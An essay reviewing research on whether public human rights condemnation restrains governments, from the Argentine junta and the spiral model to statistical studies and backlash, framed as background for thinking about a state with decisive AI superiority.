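# Does naming and shaming restrain powerful states? The evidence, and what it implies for a state with decisive AI superiority

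## What is naming and shaming, and how could it restrain a government?

Naming and shaming means publicly identifying a government as responsible for an abuse and condemning it, in order to change its conduct. Campaign groups such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch investigate abuses and publish what they find. United Nations bodies pass resolutions against particular governments and send investigators. Other states condemn the government too. The press reports all of this to a wider public and is sometimes the first to report an abuse.

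The standards behind the practice go back to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948 as a statement of principles, with no means of enforcement. Research on whether condemnation works has mostly focused on physical integrity rights, meaning freedom from killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment. Risse and Sikkink chose a similar core of rights in *The socialization of international human rights norms into domestic practices*, the opening chapter of an influential 1999 book, because governments around the world accept these rights in principle and usable records of abuses go back to the mid-1970s.

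It is harder for condemnation to restrain a great power than a small, indebted dictatorship. Artificial intelligence might produce a new kind of great power, a state with decisive AI superiority, meaning a lead in AI so large that no other state or coalition could resist it militarily or economically. Whether outside opinion would still matter to such a state depends on how condemnation hurts a government.

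Argentina in the late 1970s is an example of naming and shaming. The military took power in March 1976 and began detaining and torturing its opponents, many of whom never reappeared. That September its forces seized an American student in Buenos Aires and tortured her at the Campo de Mayo detention center. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, she was released after four weeks of pressure from the American public and the US embassy. She then named prisoners who had disappeared and lobbied Congress to cut military aid to Argentina.

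Human Rights Watch reports that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance announced plans to cut military aid to Argentina from the $32 million recommended by the Ford administration to $15.7 million, citing the country's human rights record. In 1978 Congress banned all military sales, aid, loans and training. The Carter administration also opposed or abstained on 23 loans to Argentina from international lenders. In July 1978 the US Export-Import Bank cancelled a loan to an American company that had bid for work on an Argentine dam. According to CADAL's *Human Rights and Economic Policy Under the Argentine Military Dictatorship*, restoring the loan required improvements in human rights, including a visit by the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, the regional watchdog. The visit took place while the dictatorship still ruled, and Dauer (2021) studies it in *A Visita da Comissão Interamericana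 de Direitos Humanos na Argentina*.

It is harder to say how much all this changed the junta's conduct. According to the US government's own history, the *Argentina Declassification Project*, American officials disagreed about how fast the record was improving, and by early 1977 most believed that the leftist guerrillas had already lost. Any later fall in killings may therefore have happened partly because the junta had few enemies left. Human Rights Watch reports that the pressure ended with Carter's presidency, after the 1979 revolution in Nicaragua had shifted Washington's security worries to Central America.

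### Four channels and one condition

A reputational cost is any loss a government suffers because others think worse of it. The target (the government being condemned) can suffer such losses through four channels.

Argentina mainly faced third-party penalties, in which outsiders who have heard the condemnation cut aid, trade, investment or loans. South Africa under apartheid is the larger example. Risse and Sikkink argue that the consensus against racial rule led to sanctions that cut deeply into the government's resources.

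Shaming can also lead other states to withhold cooperation the target wants, such as troops, bases, intelligence, votes or a treaty. This matters more to an ambitious state than to an isolated one, because withholding help has little effect on a government that wants none. This channel also involves soft power, Joseph Nye's term for getting what one wants by attraction instead of coercion or payment, which he described in 2004 as "the ability to shape the preferences of others". As a state becomes less attractive to its friends, it has to buy or force help that they used to volunteer.

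Domestic pressure comes from the target's voters, courts, legislators, opposition parties and protesters, who may use foreign criticism against their government. The strength of this pressure depends on what those people are free to do and whether they care about the victims.

The last channel is officials' wish for esteem. Risse and Sikkink borrow the political scientist James Fearon's distinction between ordinary rules, which take the form "do X to get Y", and norms, which take the form "good people do X". People may follow a norm only because they want others to think well of them, or want to think well of themselves. In their case studies, Risse and Sikkink found many changes that seemed to happen because leaders cared what other leaders thought of them. They concede that it is often impossible to do the research needed to separate this motive from fear of punishment or desire for aid.

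All four channels depend on someone exposing the abuse and attributing it to the government. A government faces no consequences abroad for a massacre that nobody reports or that the world blames on bandits. Governments know this, and one way they can lower the risk is to disable the people who do the reporting. *Assault on Civil Society*, a study of crackdowns on non-governmental organizations in all countries from 1990 to 2013, proposes that governments choose their methods according to how immediate the threat is. By this account, violence is useful against an immediate threat such as a protest, but it can damage the government's legitimacy, add to its criminal liability and stir up more opposition, so governments prefer administrative means against slower threats.

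### The boomerang and the spiral

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink gave the best-known account of how victims activate these channels in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). Their "boomerang" starts when a government represses or shuts out a local group. The group turns to international campaign organizations, which rally foreign governments and international institutions to press that government. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* describes the path as local, then international, then local again. Sikkink later restated the model in *Patterns of Dynamic Multilevel Governance and the Insider-Outsider Coalition* (2005), stressing that local movements supply most of the early pressure and most of the facts. Once the issue is on the international agenda, though, it gains its own supporters there.

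Some campaigns start at the international level instead. *Inverting the Boomerang (2017)* deals with those that international organizations start after hitting an obstacle in international policy, and that then move to the local level and back. A government can presumably dismiss such a campaign as foreign meddling more easily than one its own citizens began.

The boomerang also depends on which institutions are open to campaigners. Sikkink classifies activism by whether domestic and international institutions are open, and the boomerang belongs where the domestic ones are closed and the international ones are open. If both are closed, activists have little chance. Critics in large democracies can usually go to court or to the legislature, but Sikkink points out that openness varies by issue. A democracy with an amnesty law, for example, is closed on the question of past crimes. By the same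 reasoning, a democracy with secret prisons is closed on the question of those prisons, and its critics may need to seek support abroad.

A boomerang is a single throw. The "spiral model", which Risse, Sikkink and Stephen Ropp developed with a team of colleagues in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), turns it into a longer struggle with five phases. Risse and Ropp, in *Introduction and overview*, the first chapter of that book's sequel, describe them in this order:

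1. Repression. An authoritarian government abuses its people, and so little information escapes that its opponents cannot make it answer for anything. This phase tends to be long.
2. Denial. Campaigners gather enough evidence to accuse the government, which rejects the charge and usually the right of outsiders to bring it. Risse and Ropp treat even an outraged denial as progress, because the government has now entered an argument about the norm.
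3. Tactical concessions. To quiet its critics, the government frees a few prisoners, tolerates some demonstrations or signs a treaty. It expects these gestures to be cheap. Domestic groups use the opening to organize, and the government then faces a choice between harsher repression and bigger concessions.
4. Prescriptive status. The government ratifies treaties, changes its laws and creates human rights institutions, and its officials speak of the norms as valid.
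5. Rule-consistent behavior. Conduct comes to match the law and stays that way, as local reformers with foreign support get the better of their opponents at home.

Activist networks keep the target government on the international agenda and give the domestic opposition legitimacy and some physical protection. The government then faces pressure both "from above" and "from below," and the longer this lasts, the fewer ways it has to continue its repression. Risse and Sikkink argue that rulers almost always start by changing just enough to recover aid or stay in office, and that belief in the norms comes later. That belief often comes with new leaders. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos adopted some human rights norms because it suited him, while Corazon Aquino's government, after democratization, saw them as part of the state's identity. Shaming may therefore work more by helping to replace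 abusive rulers than by persuading them.

The evidence for the model came from eleven countries, including Chile, Poland, Guatemala, Kenya and Indonesia. None was a great power, and Risse and Ropp acknowledge that the original project did not examine compliance by the United States or China. The project also assumed that a core of developed democracies followed the norms and could teach them to others, and it largely neglected what happens when one of those democracies breaks them. Later statistical work confirmed that ratifying a human rights treaty, which is one stage in the model, does not by itself produce compliance.

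Risse and Sikkink suggest one way a norm may have constrained a superpower. The Reagan administration is usually thought to have taken up democracy promotion as a weapon against leftist governments in the Soviet Union, Nicaragua and Cuba. But American elites and the American public believed in the principle, so the administration had to show some consistency. It ended up encouraging democracy in Chile and Uruguay, whose military rulers it regarded as loyal allies. On this account, the constraint came from Americans who expected their government to act on the principle it professed, and involved no foreign penalty.

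### Who can hold a great power to account?

The spiral requires someone with leverage over the target. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, asked who has that leverage when the target is strong. They define accountability as some actors having the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. Accountability operates after the fact, although the prospect of a sanction may deter an abuse in advance. Grant and Keohane distinguish seven accountability mechanisms in world politics. The last column of the table applies their analysis to very powerful democracies.

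| Mechanism | Who holds the powerful to account | What they stand to lose | Reach over a very powerful democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organization, over subordinates | Career prospects | None from outside, since it operates within organizations |
| Supervisory | States, over international organizations | Freedom to act, office | Rare; the World Trade Organization is the main exception |
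| Fiscal | Funders | Budget | None, since such a state does not live on others' money |
| Legal | Courts | Authority, in some cases liberty | Weak; such states often resist international courts |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Access to cheap capital | Weak, since such a state does not depend on markets |
| Peer | Counterparts | Ties with others and their support | Consistent |
| Public reputational | Counterparts and the wider public | Reputation, prestige, self-esteem | Consistent |

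The market entry is disputable, since the United States borrows heavily from foreigners and a government in debt has some reason to care what lenders think. Even so, the mechanisms that can take away a budget or an office mostly don't reach a very powerful democracy, and those that do reach it across a range of issues work through other people's opinions and their willingness to help.

Voters are not among the seven mechanisms because there is no global electorate. Grant and Keohane regard domestic democracy as important but insufficient, since even democratic governments favor their own citizens over foreigners. This seriously limits how well domestic pressure can protect people abroad, because voters will punish their leaders for torturing foreigners only if they object to the torture.

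Peer and reputational accountability may apply to a great power and still do little to restrain it. Grant and Keohane hold that any accountability mechanism needs standards, information and sanctions to work. They think information may be the easiest to secure, because modern communications let so many people publish what they know. Standards are less secure because they can conflict. In 1999 NATO went to war against Serbia over Kosovo without authority under the UN Charter, and an independent commission nevertheless judged the war legitimate because it protected an innocent population. A government accused of aggression can therefore argue that its war was legitimate even if it was illegal. Sanctions are the weakest of the three, because no world government exists to impose them. They depend on whoever has the power and the incentive to act, and the history of the trade regime suggests that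 this works among states of roughly equal power.

The United States had no equal in 2003. In the debates before the invasion of Iraq, France, Germany and Russia tried soft balancing, which means opposing a dominant state by denying it legitimacy, votes or access rather than by using arms. Grant and Keohane note that there was no firm consensus on what would make the attack legitimate, that the United States controlled vast material resources, including force, and that its public did not turn on its leaders when foreigners criticized them. They write that a state in that position may be "largely immune from sanctions", as the United States was in 2003. Keohane went a little further the next year in *Accountability in World Politics* (2006), writing that extremely powerful states seem "virtually immune from accountability if they refuse to accept it".

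Two theorists made this judgment within two years of the invasion, without measurements to support it. It concerns punishment that others could impose at the time. Slower losses, such as allies declining the next request, would hardly have shown up by then.

Grant and Keohane also recognize a restraint that involves no judgment of guilt. A negotiation constraint limits a state because it needs others' agreement, not because it is being held to a standard. An ally imposes one by refusing a base because the rent is too low, or by demanding a trade concession in return. Grant and Keohane rate these constraints above accountability for relatively powerful states, but add that they weaken on any single issue as the state grows stronger. An ally that refuses troops to get better terms looks the same from outside as one that refuses out of disgust, though only the second refusal is a result of shaming.

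### A condition for restraint

A line of arithmetic can tie the four channels to the need for exposure. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the literature. Suppose a government stops an abuse when

p × (T + C + D + E) > B

Here p is the chance that someone exposes the abuse and attributes it to the government. T stands for third-party penalties, C for withheld cooperation, D for domestic pressure and E for loss of esteem, each measured by how much it would harm the government after exposure. B is the government's benefit from the abuse, measured on the same scale.

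Suppose a state that depends on foreign aid and trade gains 10 from an abuse, with p = 0.8, T = 6, C = 5, D = 2 and E = 1. Its expected loss is 0.8 × 14 = 11.2, which is more than the benefit, so the government stops. A great power with the same chance of exposure and the same benefit faces a smaller loss. Few outsiders can penalize it, so T is only 1. It can do more by itself, so C is 3. Its voters are freer to object, so D is 4, and E is still 1. The expected loss is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, which is less than the benefit, so the abuse continues.

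Secrecy could make abuse worthwhile for the dependent state. Cutting the chance of exposure from 0.8 to 0.7 would lower its expected loss to 9.8, just below the benefit of 10, so a journalist or monitor there may be enough to deter it. The great power would carry on even if exposure were certain, because it would lose 9 and gain 10. Better reporting alone therefore cannot restrain it. Either one of its losses has to grow or the abuse has to become less useful.

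The formula treats a government as a single, calculating decision-maker that knows in advance what consequences it will face for abuse. It also adds those consequences together as if they were independent, though in practice one can increase another, as when foreign penalties embolden a domestic opposition. The formula fits the bargaining in the early phases of the spiral better than it fits the later phases, when new leaders stop seeing the abuse as a benefit and B shrinks.

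D can also be negative. Condemnation sometimes produces a backlash, in which the target hardens its conduct or its public supports that conduct more strongly. If foreign criticism rallies the great power's voters behind their government so that D falls from 4 to −2, the expected cost of continuing the abuse drops from 7.2 to 2.4.

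## Does public condemnation improve human rights on average?

Before 2008, arguments about whether condemnation works relied mostly on case histories. Supporters cited South Africa, Chile and Eastern Europe, while doubters cited China, Cuba and Iran, where severe abuses continued through years of criticism. Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) was the first global statistical analysis of the question, and much of the later work has tried to explain, qualify or overturn its findings.

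### Political rights improve a little, terror does not

Hafner-Burton compared 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and counted condemnation from three sources: Amnesty International's press releases and background reports on each country, articles about human rights there in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and resolutions of the United Nations Commission on Human Rights. Her main index runs from 0 to 3, according to how many of these sources criticized the country that year.

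She then looked at abuses in the following year. She measured "political terror", meaning violations of physical integrity rights, on a scale from 0 to 8 that coders derive from the US State Department's annual reports. For abuses of political rights, such as rigged elections, she used a scale of 0 to 6 from Freedom House, an American research group. She controlled for past abuse, wealth, population, democracy, war and treaty ratification.

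Each additional source of criticism was associated with a 0.055-point rise in terror on the eight-point scale, so a country criticized by all three sources scored about 0.17 points worse than a country criticized by none. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Torture rose by 0.047 points per source and disappearances by 0.029, on scales from 0 to 2, and neither rise is likely to be due to chance. Abuses of political rights fell by 0.019 points per source, but that could be due to chance.

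The contrast grew when the gap between criticism and outcome was longer. Five years after the criticism, terror was 0.21 points higher per source and abuses of political rights were 0.07 points lower. After ten years the estimates had the same signs, but neither was statistically significant. Overall, terror showed no sign of falling and some signs of a small rise, but this evidence is too weak to conclude that shaming backfires.

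Hafner-Burton thinks some governments cannot stop the terror, while others use it to offset their reforms. She finds examples of both in Nigeria. General Sani Abacha, who seized power in November 1993, held local elections partly in response to foreign pressure, but terrorized citizens to keep them from the polls. The elections looked like reform, but the terror kept them from threatening his rule. Olusegun Obasanjo, who was elected president after Abacha's death, wanted reform and passed new laws, but could not stop ethnic and local fighting that killed almost 1,000 people within a few months. Hafner-Burton concedes that she cannot distinguish these two situations with her statistics.

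*Women's rights INGO shaming and the government respect for women's rights* (Murdie and Peksen, 2015) reports that governments under pressure were more inclined to improve rights that did not threaten their own power, such as women's social and economic rights. If this holds generally, condemnation helps victims most when respecting their rights poses little threat to the government.

### Criticism works better in company

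Hafner-Burton's index treats criticism from different sources as interchangeable. Murdie and Davis, in *Shaming and Blaming* (2012), asked whether campaigners' criticism has any effect by itself, or only when others join in. They used Reuters reports from 1992 to 2004, sorted by who did what to whom. For example, Human Rights Watch's demand for action from the Macedonian government on November 1, 2001, counted as one event. Their data cover the activities of more than 400 human rights organizations in about 130 states, with roughly 1,300 observations, each for one country in one year.

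Murdie and Davis found that campaigners' criticism alone did not improve physical integrity rights. Criticism improved them when many rights groups were active inside the country, or when foreign governments, intergovernmental organizations or outside individuals also pressed the government. The effect was stronger when both conditions held. In *Shaming and blaming*, their summary for OpenGlobalRights, they judge the outside pressure more important, because improvement is likely under heavy outside attention even where no international rights group has a presence.

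This is close to what the boomerang model predicts, but why the pressure works is less clear. In *Is Talk Cheap?*, a review of this research, Greenberg (2018) notes that Murdie and Davis controlled for dependence on foreign aid, and infers that governments must be protecting their reputations. But a government that receives no aid may still fear sanctions or lost trade. Foreign governments also choose when to speak up. If they tend to join campaigns that already look likely to succeed, their participation will seem more effective than it is.

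The type of government may matter too. As Greenberg recounts, Cullen Hendrix and Wendy Wong (2013) studied Amnesty's reports and urgent appeals along with Western press coverage, and found that criticism was associated with fewer abuses in autocracies but not in democracies. They reason that an autocrat may have counted on secrecy when deciding to commit an abuse, so exposure can change whether it seems worthwhile. In a democracy, a foreign report adds little because the local press has often reported the abuse already and the government has gone ahead anyway.

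Hafner-Burton had tested for a difference between regimes and concluded there was none, but her estimates point in the same direction as Hendrix and Wong's. In undemocratic countries, criticism had almost no association with later terror. In democratic ones, each additional source of criticism was associated with a rise in terror of about 0.12 points, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. So neither study gives much reason to expect foreign criticism to improve a democracy's conduct, which matters for the case of the United States.

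Studies have also found other conditions that affect whether criticism works. James Franklin (2008) found that criticism reduced repression in Latin America only where countries depended heavily on foreign capital. Kahn-Nisser, in *For better or worse* (2020), studied reports by UN treaty bodies, the expert committees that monitor human rights treaties. Reports that combined criticism with acknowledgment of progress were followed by better protection, while reports that only criticized or only praised were followed by worse protection. Kahn-Nisser argues that balanced reports help officials work out how to carry out their treaty obligations. If so, the reports act as advice as much as shaming, and would help only a government willing to take the advice. The political scientist Rochelle Terman said in an interview with UChicago News that results also depend on the relationship between the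 critic and the target.

### Killing may respond differently

The most encouraging results come from research on the worst abuses. In *J'Accuse!* (2012), Krain tested whether criticism by campaign groups, the press and international organizations reduced the severity of ongoing genocides and politicides (mass killings of people for their political affiliation) in the decades up to 2008. According to Greenberg, it did, but Krain found no effect when he applied the same test to the broader scales of terror and torture that other researchers use. So a government under scrutiny might scale back its massacres but continue to torture prisoners.

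DeMeritt (2012), in *International Organizations and Government Killing*, studied governments' one-sided killing of civilians. In her theory, leaders decide to have people killed and delegate the killing to individual perpetrators, and outside attention worsens the consequences for those responsible. She found that criticism by campaign groups and the United Nations reduced both the likelihood and the severity of such killing. The criticism was more effective at preventing killing than at limiting the death toll once killing was under way.

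Studies that look only at what governments do after condemnation leave out the abuses that fear of condemnation prevents. Campaigns begin in response to abuse, as OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* points out, so a government that behaves well because it fears a campaign never appears in the data as a success. The omitted benefit could be larger than the one these studies measure.

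These studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. A combined scale can hide a fall in killing if political imprisonment rises by the same number of points. But when Hafner-Burton examined killing separately, her estimates still pointed toward an increase after criticism, with borderline statistical significance in one version, while DeMeritt found a decrease. They used different measures of killing, but their disagreement about the direction of the effect suggests a deeper problem in comparing condemned countries with the rest.

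### Who gets condemned, and when

Campaigners do not choose their targets at random, so condemned countries already differ from uncondemned ones. This selection problem can make condemnation look harmful when it has no effect or even helps.

Suppose 100 countries all score 4 this year on a ten-point scale of abuse. In 50 of them an insurgency is about to begin, and abuse will rise to 6 next year whatever anyone says. In the other 50 it will stay at 4. Campaigners hear from local contacts where trouble is coming, so they condemn 40 of the endangered countries and only 10 of the calm ones. Condemnation has no effect at all. The averages a year later are:

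Condemned: (40 × 6 + 10 × 4) / 50 = 5.6

Not condemned: (10 × 6 + 40 × 4) / 50 = 4.4

Condemnation appears to have raised abuse by 1.2 points. Controlling for past abuse does not change this estimate, because every country started at 4. Suppose instead that condemnation lowers abuse by 0.5 points in each condemned country. Those countries would then average 5.1, and condemnation would still appear to raise abuse by 0.7 points.

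Selection can also make condemnation look more effective than it is. If abuse rises from 4 to 8 in a crisis and falls to 5 when the crisis passes, campaigners who spoke up at the peak will see a 3-point drop they didn't cause. Studies of ongoing massacres, such as Krain's, must account for this, because killing at its height has more room to fall than to rise.

Economists often deal with selection by finding an "instrument," something that makes condemnation more likely but has no other connection to abuse. They then estimate the effect of condemnation using only the part that the instrument predicts. Hafner-Burton tried this for terror with the size of a country's armed forces and its record of missing votes in the UN General Assembly, but these predicted condemnation too weakly to be reliable. For political rights, she added American military aid and development aid. This set of instruments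 predicted condemnation well, and the estimated improvement grew from 0.019 to 0.123 points per source. Selection may therefore have obscured most of a real benefit. But aid can also change a government's conduct directly, for instance when donors attach conditions to it, which would make it an invalid instrument.

*Human Rights "Naming & Shaming" and Civil War Violence* (2012) reports that UN criticism seemed to reduce violence in civil wars, but the estimated effects of criticism changed in size and even direction depending on whether the analysis used instrumental variables or only a time lag. The article concludes that yearly data cannot separate the possible mechanisms, and calls for data recorded at shorter intervals. For example, if a massacre in March prompts a UN resolution in April and the army kills again in November, a single score for that year cannot show whether the resolution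 restrained anyone.

The Universal Periodic Review offers something closer to an experiment, because the UN Human Rights Council examines every member state's record and drew lots to decide the order. Comparisons based on this lottery suggest that a review leads states to hold more domestic trials of officials for abuses and grant more amnesties to political opponents, but to set up fewer truth commissions. The last effect could mean that governments are hiding evidence. These comparisons test routine scrutiny, though, and its effects may differ from those of a campaign against one offender.

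Survey experiments have also become popular because researchers can randomly choose who reads a criticism. Bassan-Nygate (2025), in *How Does Shaming Human Rights Violators Abroad Shape Attitudes at Home?*, ran two in the United States. Respondents who learned that their government had criticized an abusive foreign country approved of their government more and thought it more committed to human rights. They also became slightly more tolerant of abuses at home. Randomization makes it much clearer that the criticism caused these changes, but the experiments measured only opinions. Researchers cannot randomly assign condemnation to governments and measure the effect on abuses. The results do suggest that governments might keep condemning others, even when it does no good, because it wins approval from their own voters.

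### Scores that worsen as monitoring improves

The findings also depend on whether the scores are reliable. For the two scales that most of these studies use, coders grade each country based on annual reports by the State Department and Amnesty. Christopher Fariss (2014), whose work Greenberg describes, argued that the standard behind the grades has become stricter because monitors now search harder, look in more places and classify more acts as abuse. He found that a statistical model that lets the standard change fitted the data better than one that holds it constant. Human rights around the world seem to deteriorate under the constant standard but improve once the model allows for the change.

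Greenberg concludes that the studies probably understate the benefits of shaming, because stricter grading hides improvement. This would be a concern if grading became stricter everywhere at the same pace, but Hafner-Burton's models compare countries within the same year, which removes a worldwide drift. The remaining bias comes from uneven monitoring.

If Amnesty sends investigators to a country, it will publish more about that country and find more victims, who then count toward the country's human rights score. An investigation can therefore raise both recorded condemnation and recorded abuse even if the government's conduct hasn't changed.

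Missing information can distort the picture in the other direction. Smidt, Perera and colleagues (2020) note in *Silencing Their Critics* that some governments restrict local groups to keep facts from campaigners abroad. A government that succeeds may draw less criticism while treating people worse. This can make uncriticized countries look more abusive, unless the scores also miss the abuse, in which case the country looks better than it is.

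Counts of press releases are a crude measure of pressure. In Hafner-Burton's example, Amnesty issued eight press releases and eleven background reports on Iran in 2000, for a total of nineteen. A note about one prisoner counts as much as an indictment of the whole security service. The total measures how much Amnesty published, not whether anyone in Tehran or an allied capital paid attention. It also doesn't track the severity of abuse very well. Eleven countries had the worst possible terror score that year, but only China, Russia and Sierra Leone were among Amnesty's ten most frequent targets. The United States and the United Kingdom were also on that list, despite much better scores.

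### The case for a longer view

Sikkink and Ann Marie Clark (2013) answered some of the pessimism about human rights by arguing that better information creates an illusion of decline, because the world looks worse as activists expose more abuse. The spiral model also predicts denial and shallow concessions before any lasting change. A study that checks a government's conduct one year after a press release may therefore observe it partway through this process, and a rise in repression at that point would not refute the model.

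Fariss's corrected trend supports this view, but David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov (2018) dispute that respect for human rights has improved overall, as Albek notes in *The End of Shame?* (2025). Even if it has, the trend does not show that condemnation caused the improvement. Albek also observes that the spiral model's successes clustered around the end of the Cold War, when international conditions unusually favored democracy and human rights. Latin American juntas and South Africa's apartheid government might have lost power in those years even with less foreign criticism.

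Hafner-Burton's ten-year test found no decline in political terror, so it offers little support for the view that condemnation works in the long run. It is also weak evidence against that view, because many other things can affect repression over a decade. The larger problem is that the theory allows repression to rise before it falls and sets no deadline for the fall, so almost any record is consistent with it. The theory would be easier to test if its defenders said how long each phase should last.

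The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's recent review, *Naming and shaming*, found mixed results and limited evidence about what makes shaming effective. It covers 23 reports, only two of which deal with mass atrocities directly. The others deal with related outcomes such as civilian killings. An earlier version, *The Effect of Naming And Shaming on Mass Atrocities and Closely-Related Outcomes*, found moderate evidence for one helpful factor, having an intergovernmental organization do the shaming. This agrees with DeMeritt's result for the United Nations and with Murdie and Davis's emphasis on outside pressure.

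Reviewers also read the same studies differently. *Can Shaming Promote Human Rights?* (Kinzelbach and Lehmann, 2015) sees robust evidence that shaming can have a positive impact. Albek writes that most quantitative studies find little or no effect. Both can be right, since shaming may work under some conditions but do very little on average. On present evidence, its average effect on torture and other physical abuse is probably close to zero, with better results for some political rights and perhaps for reducing killings.

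### Great powers are a handful of cases

An average over more than 100 countries provides little evidence about the few that dominate world politics. Hafner-Burton's main analysis of terror has 1,803 observations, each covering one country in one year. Her terror scores begin in 1981 and the model uses scores from three earlier years, so each country contributes at most 17 observations. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council therefore contribute at most 85, or under 5% of the total.

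Suppose condemnation lowered abuse by 0.1 points in ordinary countries and raised it by 0.5 points in those five. If every observation counted equally, abuse would fall by about 0.07 points on average. A researcher looking only at that average would report a modest success and miss the rise in abuse among the great powers.

Hafner-Burton checked whether a few heavily publicized countries, including the United States, China and Russia, were driving her results, and found that they were not. Her check gave each of these countries its own baseline level of abuse, which keeps unusual cases from distorting the global average but does not estimate how any of them responds to criticism. Kinzelbach and Lehmann conclude that shaming works on economically strong and weak states alike. But many rich countries need allies and export markets far more than the United States or China does, so success with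 them does not show that shaming would work on those two.

These studies also mostly measure how a state treats people under its own rule, which Greenberg explains by saying that the relationship between state and citizen is central to human rights. But much of the criticism of great powers concerns people elsewhere, such as civilians they bomb, prisoners in their overseas jails, or the population of a country they have invaded. The periods studied are also limited, since Hafner-Burton's data end in 2000, before the American war on terror, and Murdie and Davis's end in 2004, the year after the invasion of Iraq.

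Findings about abuses against a state's own citizens could overstate or understate the effect of condemnation when the victims are foreigners. Domestic pressure is likely to be weaker, since voters may care less about foreigners. But foreign victims, unlike a dissident imprisoned at home, often have a government of their own that can respond by closing a base, withdrawing troops or refusing a treaty.

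## When does condemnation provoke defiance?

In an essay for Public Seminar and then in her book *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Rochelle Terman argues that the effect of condemnation depends heavily on the relationship between critic and target. A government that criticizes a friend puts a useful relationship at risk, so the friend has reason to believe the critic cares about the abuse, and reason to give way. A rival has no such relationship to lose, so the target can dismiss its criticism as a smear, and leaders who defy it may become more popular at home.

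The same consequences affect who speaks up. Governments tend to stay quiet about their friends' abuses and condemn their rivals' loudly, so by Terman's account shaming is most common where it is least likely to work. This could help explain why global studies find average effects so close to zero. Suppose rivals issue 80 of every 100 condemnations and each raises abuse by 0.1 points, while friends issue the other 20 and each lowers abuse by 0.4 points. The average effect would be zero, even though every condemnation changed the level of abuse.

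Aloisi (2024) reviews Terman's *The Geopolitics of Shaming* and recounts its main cases. The United States was reluctant to condemn Saudi Arabia harshly for the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi because it had economic and strategic ties to lose. Terman suggests that the Saudi government released some dissidents in response to the limited American criticism, and that sustained pressure would have won larger reforms. The claim about sustained pressure is hard to check, because the Biden administration later recognized the crown prince's immunity. Western governments condemned Iran much more loudly after it sentenced Sakineh Mohammadi Ashtiani to death by stoning for adultery. Iran accused them of spreading propaganda and pointed to American executions. Yet it never carried out the stoning and released her in 2014, so a government may defy its critics in public and still give way.

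Uganda does not fit the theory easily. Some versions of a 2009 bill against homosexuality included the death penalty. Western governments condemned the bill, and donors suspended aid. Ugandan politicians then presented it as a defense of national sovereignty. According to Terman, President Yoweri Museveni wanted a milder solution, but he signed the bill in public. It was later struck down on a technicality. Because the critics were donors rather than rivals, and had suspended aid, Uganda should have been inclined to comply if only its relationship with them mattered. The subject of their criticism seems to have mattered too.

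### Peer review at the United Nations

*The relational politics of shame* (Terman and Voeten, 2017) tested the theory on the recommendations that governments make to each other in the Universal Periodic Review. The government under review first presents a report on itself. Other states then share 140 minutes to comment and make recommendations. Campaign groups may submit information, but only governments speak in the session. The government under review must then declare which recommendations it accepts, and it has four and a half years to act on them before its next review. Every UN member took part in the first cycle, from 2008 to 2011, but the United States refused to participate in its own review in 2025.

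Terman and Voeten sorted 41,066 recommendations into three levels of severity. Governments accepted 96% of the mildest, which offered praise or asked for very little, such as sharing good practices. They accepted 84% of the middle group, which asked for action in general terms, and 56% of the most severe, which demanded a change in behavior.

States went easier on their partners. When two states' UN voting records were one standard deviation more alike, the reviewer's recommendations were 0.13 points milder on the three-point scale. Recommendations from formal allies were 0.04 points milder, and those from countries that bought arms from the state under review were about 0.09 points milder. These differences are small, but a single review could be very lenient. In Tunisia's 2008 review, more than 50 of the 64 states that spoke congratulated the government on its record. Japan, a donor, called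 the country a model of democracy, and France avoided the subject of torture.

Governments were also more likely to accept criticism from partners. Terman and Voeten controlled for the issue and severity of each recommendation, so they were comparing similar demands from different states. The chance of acceptance rose by 6 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in how similarly the two states voted at the UN, and by 8 points for the most demanding recommendations. Governments were 5 to 7 points more likely to accept a recommendation from a country that sold them arms. The results for military alliances and foreign aid were less consistent.

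The strongest result therefore concerns states with a similar outlook, which may agree about which reforms are reasonable. A friendly government may also know what the target already plans to do and recommend that. Controlling for eight broad issues and three levels of severity would not rule this out. Two recommendations about torture can both demand a change in behavior, even though one is for a training course and the other is for the prosecution of a general.

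Terman and Voeten also caution that their results cannot show whether the review changes how governments treat people. They cite UPR Info, the organization that compiled the records, which found that governments had at least partly carried out 48% of accepted recommendations within two and a half years, compared with 19% of the others. But governments presumably accept the reforms they find easiest, and might have made many of them anyway.

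### Why a whole nation can feel accused

Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, offers an explanation that fits Uganda better. He draws on psychologists' distinction between guilt about a bad act, which a person can stop or make up for, and shame, which implies a defect in the person that may be much harder to fix. Snyder reserves the word "shaming" for criticism that humiliates its target by implying such a defect.

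People can feel this humiliation on behalf of a group. According to psychologist Henri Tajfel's social identity theory, people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, and favor their own group even when they were assigned to it arbitrarily. A citizen who had no part in an abuse may therefore feel insulted when foreigners condemn the country for it. Snyder expects anger or denial to follow. Religious leaders and other established elites can then tell people that outsiders despise their way of life and recruit them to defend it. If the resulting movement builds lasting institutions, campaigners may end up further from their goal than when they started.

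It is difficult to condemn a government without seeming to condemn its people. Snyder looked at the ten most recent Human Rights Watch reports as of March 2019 and judged that six to eight of them shamed a government. In all ten, the abuse or neglect reflected attitudes widespread in the society, such as prejudice against disabled people or hostility to immigrants. Human Rights Watch's policy is to accuse officials and individual violators, not nations or religions, but people who share those attitudes may still feel accused.

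Foreign condemnation can provoke retaliation against local activists. In 2002, a Nigerian court sentenced Amina Lawal to death by stoning for adultery, and the international campaign to save her spread stereotypes about Muslims and incorrect information about the case. According to Aloisi, local human rights groups faced retaliation for their association with the campaign and asked for the foreign pressure to stop.

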